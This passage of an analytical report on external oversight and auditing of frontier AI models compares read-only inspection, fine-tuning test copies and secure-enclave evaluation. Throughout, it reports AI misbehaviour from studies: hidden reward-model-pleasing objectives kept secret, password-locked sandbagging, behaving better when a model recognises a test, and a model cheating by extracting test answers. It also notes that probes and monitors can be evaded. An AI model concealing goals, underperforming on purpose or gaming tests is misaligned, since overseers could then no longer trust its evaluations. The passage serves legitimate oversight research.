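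Slower problems can also go unresolved. In the same discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee was asked what the organisation would do if a developer refused it needed access. The employee guessed that, for an unreleased model, METR would complain to the company about any rules it was breaking and probably wait until release to say anything in public. If the missing access meant that METR couldn't rule out an imminent existential risk, it would also tell the government. The employee, who develops evaluation methods and does not run evaluations, stressed that this was only a guess. This order of escalation is sensible, but it works only if someone at the end of it can act.

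These examples support a power to stop a model much more than a power to retrain one. Withdrawing a model or halting its training is a kind of write access, but it doesn't let anyone give the model new aims. A shutdown could still cause serious harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model, and an overseer could threaten one to get its way on other matters. Most of that harm would end once the model was running again, whereas an undetected backdoor could keep causing harm for as long as the model was in use.

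Retraining is also a poor emergency measure. To correct Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to know which checkpoint to go back to and what was wrong with the practice tasks. A developer usually knows this better than an outsider does. An overseer who rushes changes to an unfamiliar model could easily make it worse.

So there is a fairly good case that someone outside the company should be able to order a stop, but a weak case that overseers should repair models themselves. That person doesn't have to be the overseer, as long as they can act quickly when the overseer asks.

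All of this is compatible with letting overseers alter a test copy. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that outsiders who want to study AI systems, rather than use them for their own work, particularly need fine-tuning and access to internals. This matters for premise 2, because an overseer who is not allowed to alter even a copy could miss important faults.

### Whether findings can matter without becoming orders

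Premises 4 and 5 are in tension. If a developer acts on every fault an overseer reports, the overseer can get the changes it wants by choosing what to report. But a developer that never acts on the reports and faces no consequences isn't accountable.

Accountability depends on why a developer acts on some findings and rejects others. A developer that tossed a coin to decide whether to act on each report would be harder to steer than one that acted on every report, but it would be no more accountable.

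One way to reconcile the premises is to count consequences other than the change the overseer wanted. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced court proceedings over allegations of nepotism and whose public career fell apart, though her critics never got to make her decisions for her. Similarly, an AI company might pay a fine or lose customers after a bad report and still decide for itself what to do with the model. The premises are even easier to reconcile on Lindberg's narrower view, since a developer could be free to release whatever it liked so long as it faced punishment for refusing to explain.

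This shows that the two premises are logically consistent, but not that they will both hold in practice. Lindberg's minimum would let a developer release a dangerous model as long as it gave a full explanation, which does little about the danger in premise 1. Larger penalties would do more, but they would also leave the developer less choice.

Suppose releasing a model is worth G to the developer, and a critical report would bring a penalty S with probability p. A developer that cares only about money will release the model if G is greater than p × S. The report makes no difference if S is tiny, but if S is enormous, even a small change in p can reverse the decision. For example, if G is $100 million and S is $1 billion, the developer will release the model when p is 5% but not when p is 15%. The overseer may be able to change p by describing a fault as "serious" instead of "moderate". Premise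 4 therefore requires the expected penalty to be large enough to matter, while premise 5 requires that the overseer's choice of words not determine the decision.

The overseer's freedom in reaching its findings also matters. People leave a building whenever the smoke alarm sounds, but the alarm isn't in charge of them, because it can't choose when to sound. How much choice an overseer has depends on the standard it applies. If everyone agrees beforehand what counts as failure, and another team can repeat the test, the overseer can't easily invent a failure to get its way. A developer that acts on every failure is then following the standard, and whoever wrote the standard has more influence than the overseer. If the overseer decides afterwards what counts as failure, the same record of prompt compliance is much more worrying.

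Lindberg argues that accountability requires standards for judging conduct, and the measurement gaps Cotra pointed out make such standards hard to set for frontier AI. An overseer therefore has to rely heavily on its own judgment and may end up steering the developer without meaning to.

An overseer can also influence a developer before making any finding. Grant and Keohane note that the expectation of punishment may deter people from abusing their power, and Bovens says that many actors adjust their policies because they expect criticism. A developer might drop a plan because it knows how the overseer would react. The overseer would then have made a great deal of difference without a bad report or any visible change. This can be accountability working well if the plan was bad, or steering if the plan was fine and the overseer merely disliked it.

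An overseer whose findings matter will therefore always have some power. *The Concept(s) of Accountability* (2016), an article on global governance, makes the general point that giving someone the right to hold another to account empowers them, even if only slightly. Premise 5 is plausible only if it allows for this power. The overseer may influence the developer's decision, but something other than the overseer's wishes has to settle it.

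### Leaving the consequences to someone else

Governments often deal with this problem by separating those who find faults from those who decide what to do about them. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but usually can't enforce them. Parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency. *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability* (Waldrauch, 1998) summarises a conference at which the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell argued more broadly that isolated agencies can't keep a government accountable. He held that they need a network of independent, well-equipped bodies with the courts at its centre, and support from the press and civic groups outside it.

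Suppose an overseer finds signs that a frontier model is hiding its ability to help with bioweapons, and reports the evidence and how confident it is. The developer replies that the test was faulty. A third body, such as a regulator or a court, hears both and decides whether the release should wait. The overseer can delay the release only by convincing this body, which has also heard the developer. Because the body can act on the overseer's report, the developer can't ignore it.

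This seems the best available way to make premises 4 and 5 true together, but it still gives command to the third body, which could also abuse it. At the same conference, the political scientist Juan Linz warned against relying too heavily on courts and independent agencies, because they are not themselves accountable to the public. The arrangement is still safer than giving the same power to a private evaluator, provided that the third body must give reasons and that someone can appeal its decisions.

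It can also fail in less dramatic ways. If the third body doesn't understand the evidence, it may do whatever the overseer recommends, which would put the overseer in command. If it is timid or has no legal power, nothing will happen. The third body must also be able to see the evidence. A regulator with only the redacted public version of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic could hardly have reached its own view.

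The most useful evidence would come from disagreements. If a regulator accepted all 50 of an overseer's recommendations, the overseer might have been right every time, or the regulator might not have been checking. Cases where the evidence was weak, or where two overseers disagreed, would help to distinguish these explanations. It would support both premises if developers who rejected a recommendation and gave their reasons sometimes won and sometimes suffered for it, because the findings would then have consequences for developers without deciding the outcome.

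Comparing how a developer responds to different overseers would also help. If it fixed a fault when a well-connected evaluator reported it, but ignored the same fault when an unknown academic did, its response would depend partly on who reported the fault. Changes that no finding called for would be another sign of steering, such as adopting an overseer's views on a subject where the overseer had found nothing wrong. The time between a finding and a decision would show whether a third body can move fast enough in an emergency.

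Plans that a developer drops before inspectors report on them will be the hardest to study, because there is no finding to follow up. The best evidence would probably be in the company's internal planning documents. Embedded evaluators are the outsiders most likely to have permission to read those documents, but they would then be investigating their own influence.

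## What inspectors can learn with and without changing a test copy

The argument for read-only oversight assumes that inspection reveals what matters about a developer and its models. Researchers can test part of this assumption by training a fault into a model and counting how often auditors, either people or AI agents, find it without being told what it is. By varying what the auditors may see and do, researchers can roughly estimate how much each kind of access helps.

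### The case against black-box audits

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and will probably miss a failure that needs an unusual trigger. The auditor also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

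Each further kind of access permits new methods. With word probabilities, an auditor can search for harmful prompts by checking whether a small change to the prompt makes a bad answer more likely. With gradients, it can calculate which changes will help instead of trying them one by one. Attackers used the gradients of open models to compute some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose own gradients they didn't have. With activations, an auditor can train probes or attack the model's internal states directly. With fine-tuning, it can look for abilities that safety training has only hidden. Documents and training data help it trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

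Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. Black-box tests can find cases where it does, but no finite set of prompts can prove that it never does. If no probe could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. In practice, though, a probe may fail only because the auditor trained it poorly.

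The same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argued that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Its reasons were that this access works on any kind of model, that queries are easy to repeat, and that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The last claim is weaker now, because many models can recognise a test and may behave differently during one. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

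### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues challenged four teams to find a language model's hidden objective. The objective was to write answers that suited the quirks of reward models, even when this did nothing for the user. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters, and they can give high scores to odd features that people don't value.

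*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the three stages of training on an open model. The first stage used invented documents describing 52 of these supposed preferences, such as preferences for answers that recommended films, gave numbers needless decimal places or urged people to vote. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to act on most of the preferences but held a few back. If it acted on those too, it had probably learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a list of habits. In the third stage, they trained it to keep the aim secret. The documents had already given it a motive for secrecy, because one of the supposed preferences was strongly against answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

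*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Access seems to have made the difference. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), access to the weights and training data was enough to uncover the objective, while the team limited to the model's ordinary interface failed.

The audit of the model's internals used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate "features", some of which match recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues also got round the model's secrecy without examining its internals. Something about the preferences was revealed in 1.2% of samples when they made the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when it had to continue a third-person account of an assistant behaving strangely.

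Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced them with AI agents that could start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early guess, and when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most for success, and both are forms of read access. However, Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

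These results are encouraging for read-only oversight, but they come from a single secret that was unusually easy to find by reading the training data, because the training documents described the preferences in ordinary English. A bad aim that arose by accident from thousands of slightly flawed practice tasks would leave nothing so easy to search for.

### Larger tests of the tools

AuditBench used 56 models instead of one. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. AuditBench then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run.

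With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and used a second model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers. The most successful made the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on the models trained most thoroughly against confession. On the hardest group, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

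Two of the white-box tools were steering vectors, and using them counts as temporary write access to a test copy. One, meant to make the target more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. An auditor who alters a copy can therefore create misleading evidence as well as uncover real evidence.

Part of the trouble was that the agent used its tools badly. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming competitions, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator could probably do better with the same access.

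In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what access to a model's internals adds to talking with it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false one. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one white-box tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

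When the models' explanations were truthful, no white-box tool did better than asking the models. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no reliable benefit.

A tool can improve an auditor's predictions only up to a mathematical limit. Let Y be the model's decision in a new case X, D the decisions the auditor has already seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. Then W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)), where I measures how much W reveals about Y that D, V and X do not. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. Access to internals is therefore most useful when the model's explanation is missing or false, but even then the gain in this experiment was small, and the rules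 were very simple.

Damage to the test models may explain some of these disappointing results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that a sample of 80 models from *Pando* no longer conversed or reasoned much like the model they came from. The researchers retrained all 80 by a less damaging method, then tried the logit lens, a tool that shows a model's likeliest next words partway through its calculation. The tool's results improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that undamaged models may be easier to interpret.

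Real models could also be harder to inspect. Training one narrow fault into a model changes a small, recognisable part of it, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a fault that emerged more gradually might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour, says it is unclear whether a tool's gains on planted faults carry over to natural ones. An overseer therefore can't infer from success rates on these benchmarks what share of real faults an audit would catch.

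### Trading access for data

Developers resist giving auditors access partly to protect trade secrets. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how well extra data or computing power could make up for less access. Their auditor was a probe trained to do one audit task. They defined P(ℓ, n, p) as the best score the probe achieved with access level ℓ, n queries to the model, and p adjustable numbers in the probe. Access levels ranged from the model's answer alone, to its probabilities, to more and more of its internal layers. They measured P for every combination and drew curves through those with equal scores. If a curve connects a point with high access and few queries to one with low access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for data.

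The first task was to estimate the fairness gap of a small classifier, meaning the difference between its average predictions for two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

The second task was to catch a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The score was the chance that the probe would rank a random faked response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data it had. Access to the probabilities and all the internal layers raised the score by nearly 0.2 on average. Faking consistent calculations across several layers is harder for a developer than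 swapping one answer for another.

The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 example conversations and no internals, 0.92 with only 100 examples and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor might therefore get most of the benefit from a small part of the model's internals, which could make access easier to negotiate.

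The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were missing from their training data, averaging 0.67 against 0.99 for the familiar kind. More access made them slightly worse on one unfamiliar kind. This is probably because every lie in the training data followed an instruction to lie, so the probes may have learned to recognise the instruction. An auditor of a frontier model mostly worries about lies that nobody has collected examples of, so 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure.

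None of the access levels in the study included fine-tuning, so the study compares different degrees of read access. Whether an auditor also needs to change the model depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

| Question | What reading and running can show | What changing a test copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer train the model on? | The data, code and scoring rules | Nothing |
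| What did the monitors flag? | The logs and incident records | Nothing |
| Does the model recognise tests? | Remarks in its reasoning; signs in its activations | Little |
| Does it behave worse when it thinks a situation is real? | Results from more realistic tests or edited reasoning | A comparison with the recognition suppressed |
| Is it holding back? | Suspicious patterns and signals from probes | Whether its score jumps after a little training |
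| What is the most it could do? | A lower limit | A higher and more trustworthy limit |

### Questions the records can answer

The first two questions are about what has already happened. An auditor may want to know, for example, whether monitors flagged an incident that the published report left out. The answers are in the developer's records, so altering a model would not help find them.

Reading can also reveal things that a developer missed. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found overlooked hateful and sexual material, including material related to child abuse, in widely used public datasets. A developer who trained on one of these datasets might not have known what was in it.

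Records can be incomplete. A monitor logs only what its designers thought to look for, and a developer could leave awkward files out of what it shows the auditor. Auditors can interview staff to check for gaps. Nobody can read all of a frontier model's training data, so auditors will depend on search tools like the one in the auditing game, which work best when auditors already have some idea of what they are looking for.

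### Finding out whether a model is holding back

A model that fails a test on purpose can give the same answers as one that lacks the skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports an experiment on this problem by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. The experiment is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of auditing with and without permission to train the model.

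A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their true ability on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger, or "password". The other three were benign, though two had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming.

Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it correctly answered 11 with the password and wrongly answered 8 without it. Its reasoning for the wrong answer looked like the ordinary confusion of a weaker model.

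In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It could not train the models or use gradients. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and declared Cedar the only one fit for release. In the second phase, it had up to 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single worked example, and the team's confidence that Cedar was holding back rose from 25% to 96%. The team also withdrew its suspicion of one benign model. But it had no time to train Oak on the one kind of task where Oak underperformed, and it lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on that model. By the end, it had judged two of the five models correctly.

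The difference between one and two correct answers is far too small to prove anything. The later analysis, done when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, is more informative. One correct example from the right task brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models, while examples from other tasks did not. Some benign models' scores also rose, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

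This ambiguity often doesn't matter in a test of dangerous abilities. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. One example is also unlikely to teach a model much biology, so the model presumably had the ability already.

The game probably understates what a read-only overseer could do. The blue team was not allowed to see the red team's training records, which would have shown Cedar learning to copy a weaker model. Such records would help much less if a model had started to hold back without anyone teaching it to. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might also be harder to unlock by training than one with a password.

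Fine-tuning also shows what other people could do with a model. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed most of a model's safety training. Anyone who stole the weights could try this, and so could customers if the developer let them fine-tune the model. An auditor allowed only to read and run the finished model can't measure that risk directly.

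### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness creates a similar difficulty for tests of behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators should now assume it is always present and affects every black-box result.

Read-only access can often show that a model recognises a test. The written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark included speculation that they were being tested. Activations can also reveal recognition that never appears in a model's text. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness, so an evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of it.

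Even when inspectors know that a model recognises a test, they have to change that recognition to find out whether it affects how the model behaves. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These edits needed only run access, though of a kind that a standard interface doesn't offer.

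Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some forms of bad behaviour then became more common. An outsider would need temporary write access to a test copy to repeat this experiment.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer has built a way to make a model less suspicious during the developer's tests, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent. These requests seem reasonable, although Apollo is an evaluator with an interest in getting more access, and several of its examples come from developers' internal work. If a developer needs a method before it can trust its own results, anyone checking those results probably needs it too.

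More realistic tests would also help, and an auditor with read access to the developer's materials can build them. Researchers in a fellows programme at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that they had given an AI auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. In audits for cheating, this raised the tests' win rate in realism comparisons from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated about as often as before.

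### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An audit can also fail to produce a usable measurement when the model misbehaves openly. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions), and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide for its coding software and updated its answers to METR's questions about risk. METR doesn't list activations or fine-tuning among what it received.

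METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

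| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI had shared from other tests, which OpenAI had run itself.

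METR already knew that the model was cheating, but it lacked a good estimate of how the model would have done otherwise. Viewing the model's activations would therefore probably not have solved this problem. Fine-tuning a test copy to follow the rules might have provided that estimate, and so might tasks that were harder to cheat on.

METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. This reasoning would fail if a later model appeared to behave better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle this, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR was also reassured by OpenAI's claim that it had not trained the model against its chain of thought,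 because such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. An auditor could check the claim by reading the training code and records.

### How far anyone can read a model

Casper and colleagues hoped that a thorough understanding of a model's calculations could provide evidence that certain faults were absent. Two of the teams best placed to achieve this have since changed priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to explain neural networks fully to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into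 text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Both teams can inspect anything inside their own companies' models, but a lack of good methods limits them. An outside auditor with the same access would face the same limit.

Even so, the need for such methods is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An evaluator that repeated METR's June tests on GPT-6 Astra would learn less from its written reasoning, so it would have more reason to look at the model's activations.

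Probes can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. In the sandbagging game, they correctly flagged one of the models that was holding back, but double negatives caused false positives, and the blue team didn't trust the results enough to rely on them much. The red team was not allowed to train its models to evade probes, though Taylor and colleagues note that earlier research had shown such training can work. An auditor's probe is therefore better evidence if the developer has never trained the model against it.

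### Whether read-only access is enough

An overseer with strictly read-only access can audit much of a developer's conduct. By reading the training data, code and logs, and questioning the staff, the overseer can check whether the developer did what it said it did. Outsiders currently know least about this conduct, so read-only access alone would be a large improvement.

Inspectors have to alter a test copy, not just read and run it, to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that it would behave as well in real use as it does in tests. The evidence that altering a copy works is still thin, since the best experiment involved two sandbagging models with passwords. But reading and running alone did badly in the same experiment, and there is good reason to expect them to struggle with any model that can imitate a weaker one.

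The overseer doesn't have to make the changes itself. It could specify the examples and the training method, have the developer's engineers train a test copy, and read the training records and test the result. This would keep the overseer strictly read-only, but it would be slower and would show the developer what the overseer suspected. The overseer would also have to check that the engineers had done the training properly, because a half-hearted attempt could make a dangerous model look harmless.

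If the developer refuses both arrangements, the overseer can still publish a useful report. But the overseer should conclude only that the model did not display a dangerous ability under the test conditions, not that it doesn't have one.

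## How weights can be inspected without being handed over

Whoever controls the computer that runs a model can copy its weights, so developers have reason to worry about letting outsiders run their models. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Evaluators and developers have since looked for ways to test the weights without handing them to the inspector. The main arrangements differ in whose computer runs the tests and who can see what it is doing.

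### Visiting the developer or sending it code

The simplest arrangement is for inspectors to work on the developer's premises, as the METR team at Anthropic does. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries take with visiting auditors, including document review rooms, escorts, staff screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically. The developer may also confine sensitive work to what Brundage and colleagues call a clean room, a digital environment physically or logically isolated from everything else.

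The developer runs all the machines, so a visiting inspector would struggle to leave with a terabyte of weights. But the developer can also watch every test, and inspectors have to trust that it hasn't loaded a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. The developer can't search inspectors for what they remember, so it has to trust them not to misuse it. An inspector who visits several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

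On-site work takes a good deal of the developer's staff time, but it is flexible. If inspectors notice something odd in the morning, they can ask an engineer about it and try a new test in the afternoon.

Inspectors can instead send the developer a program. They write it using a mock model, which accepts the same inputs as the real one but has invented contents. The developer's engineers read the code, run it on the real model and send back the results. They have to read it carefully, because inspectors could cheat by hiding an instruction in the code that smuggles weights out in the results. The developer could cheat more easily, by running the code on another model or editing the results. The developer also sees the whole test, including any secret questions the inspectors hoped to reuse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing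 arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

### Returning only chosen signals

A developer can also build an interface that returns certain internal signals on request, such as the activations at one layer or the gradients for a given input. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface of this kind, with controls on all its outputs to prevent anyone from extracting too much. Inspectors can then ask follow-up questions without waiting for someone to approve new code.

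Inspectors could misuse the interface by combining many harmless-looking answers. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. The developer could also compute the signals from a different model or leave out the most revealing layers. Letting auditors see several layers helps a little, because Goyal and colleagues found that this makes false answers easier to detect. But if the interface runs on the developer's ordinary servers, inspectors still can't be sure what produced the numbers.

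### Sealing the computer against both sides

Protected hardware is meant to reduce how much the two sides have to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment on a specially designed chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the computer's operating system can't read that memory, and the chip disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run.

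An inspector and a developer who both send secrets into an enclave need to know which program will receive them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how the chip can show them, through a procedure called attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The enclave computes a hash of its software, a short string that would be completely different if anyone changed even one character of the code. The chip signs the hash, and each side compares it with the hash of the software it agreed to.

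The inspection then goes roughly as follows. One side rents the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other privileges. Both sides check the attestation, upload their code and review each other's. The developer adds its weights and the inspector adds its test questions, all over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve it. It then sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

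The code itself can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The inspector can't see exactly how the model works, but knows that the hidden code isn't sending the test questions to the developer.

If all this works, the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the secrets or fake the computation unless it colludes with the chip's manufacturer. Both sides must still trust that the manufacturer has kept its signing keys safe and that the approved software has no serious bugs. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which proposes using AI agents for audits inside enclaves, lists another risk: attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

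### Trials on real models

In the first practical test, in 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The test showed that two organisations could agree on a computation this way, but neither risked exposing a real secret.

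In August 2026 Google DeepMind allowed outsiders to use such a system on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with unpublished questions on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

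OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the testers couldn't see the weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. OpenMined makes the software and has an interest in its success. The technical report, which OpenMined wrote with Google and the other partners, describes limits to these protections. Google's model relied on some proprietary functions that would have been too hard to replace, so the partners could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it.

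Google was therefore the owner of the model, the cloud provider and part of the verification. The assurance that a cloud provider would need to collude with a chipmaker to cheat is weaker when the cloud provider is also the company under inspection, so AVERI had to trust Google more than one might assume from the phrase "cryptographic guarantees". There is no sign that Google cheated, and the trial is still a considerable improvement on sending secret questions through an ordinary interface.

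The trial was also shallow, since it used a single graphics chip and gave testers only the model's answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's main aim as keeping test questions from influencing later models. That helps with one weakness of black-box tests, but it doesn't let anyone look inside the model.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves across eight graphics chips and recorded its activations. The public account comes from Tinfoil, whose product Pour Demain used. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclaves' protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% while Pour Demain was recording activations.

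Those percentages leave out the slowdown from the recording tool itself, which has to interrupt the calculation to copy the activations even without an enclave. In timings for a second model, an ordinary unprotected run took 0.445 seconds, recording activations took 1.567 seconds, and recording them in an enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as the ordinary run. Better software could remove some of this delay. It is tolerable for a few thousand conversations, but it would add a lot of computing time to a test that needs millions.

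### Checking that it is the same model

Even a perfect inspection is of little use if the developer gives its customers a different model. A hash can serve as a fingerprint of the weights. If the inspected file and the file on the customers' servers produce the same hash, they are almost certainly identical, and nobody has to reveal the weights to compare them.

Someone still has to compute both hashes honestly. A developer could hash the inspected file twice and claim that one result came from its servers. Attestation can rule this out, but it requires the developer to run its everyday service in enclaves as well as the audit. Each server can then sign a statement of which weights it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the enclave signs the results of a safety test and publishes them in a public register, so that users can check whether the model they are using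 passed.

Inspectors can also spot-check the model's answers. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer, though small rounding differences between machines will occasionally change a token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to tell these harmless differences from suspicious ones. It cites a closely related method that almost perfectly distinguished a model from a more compressed version of itself within 300 tokens.

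Rinberg and colleagues designed their method to catch thieves who hide weights in a model's answers, but an overseer could adapt it. Inspectors could collect answers as ordinary customers, then have an enclave repeat the calculations with the fingerprinted weights. The developer wouldn't know which answers they would check. It would have to disclose the seeds. Preferably, it would also commit to them before seeing the prompts, so that it couldn't search for a seed that made a false answer look genuine.

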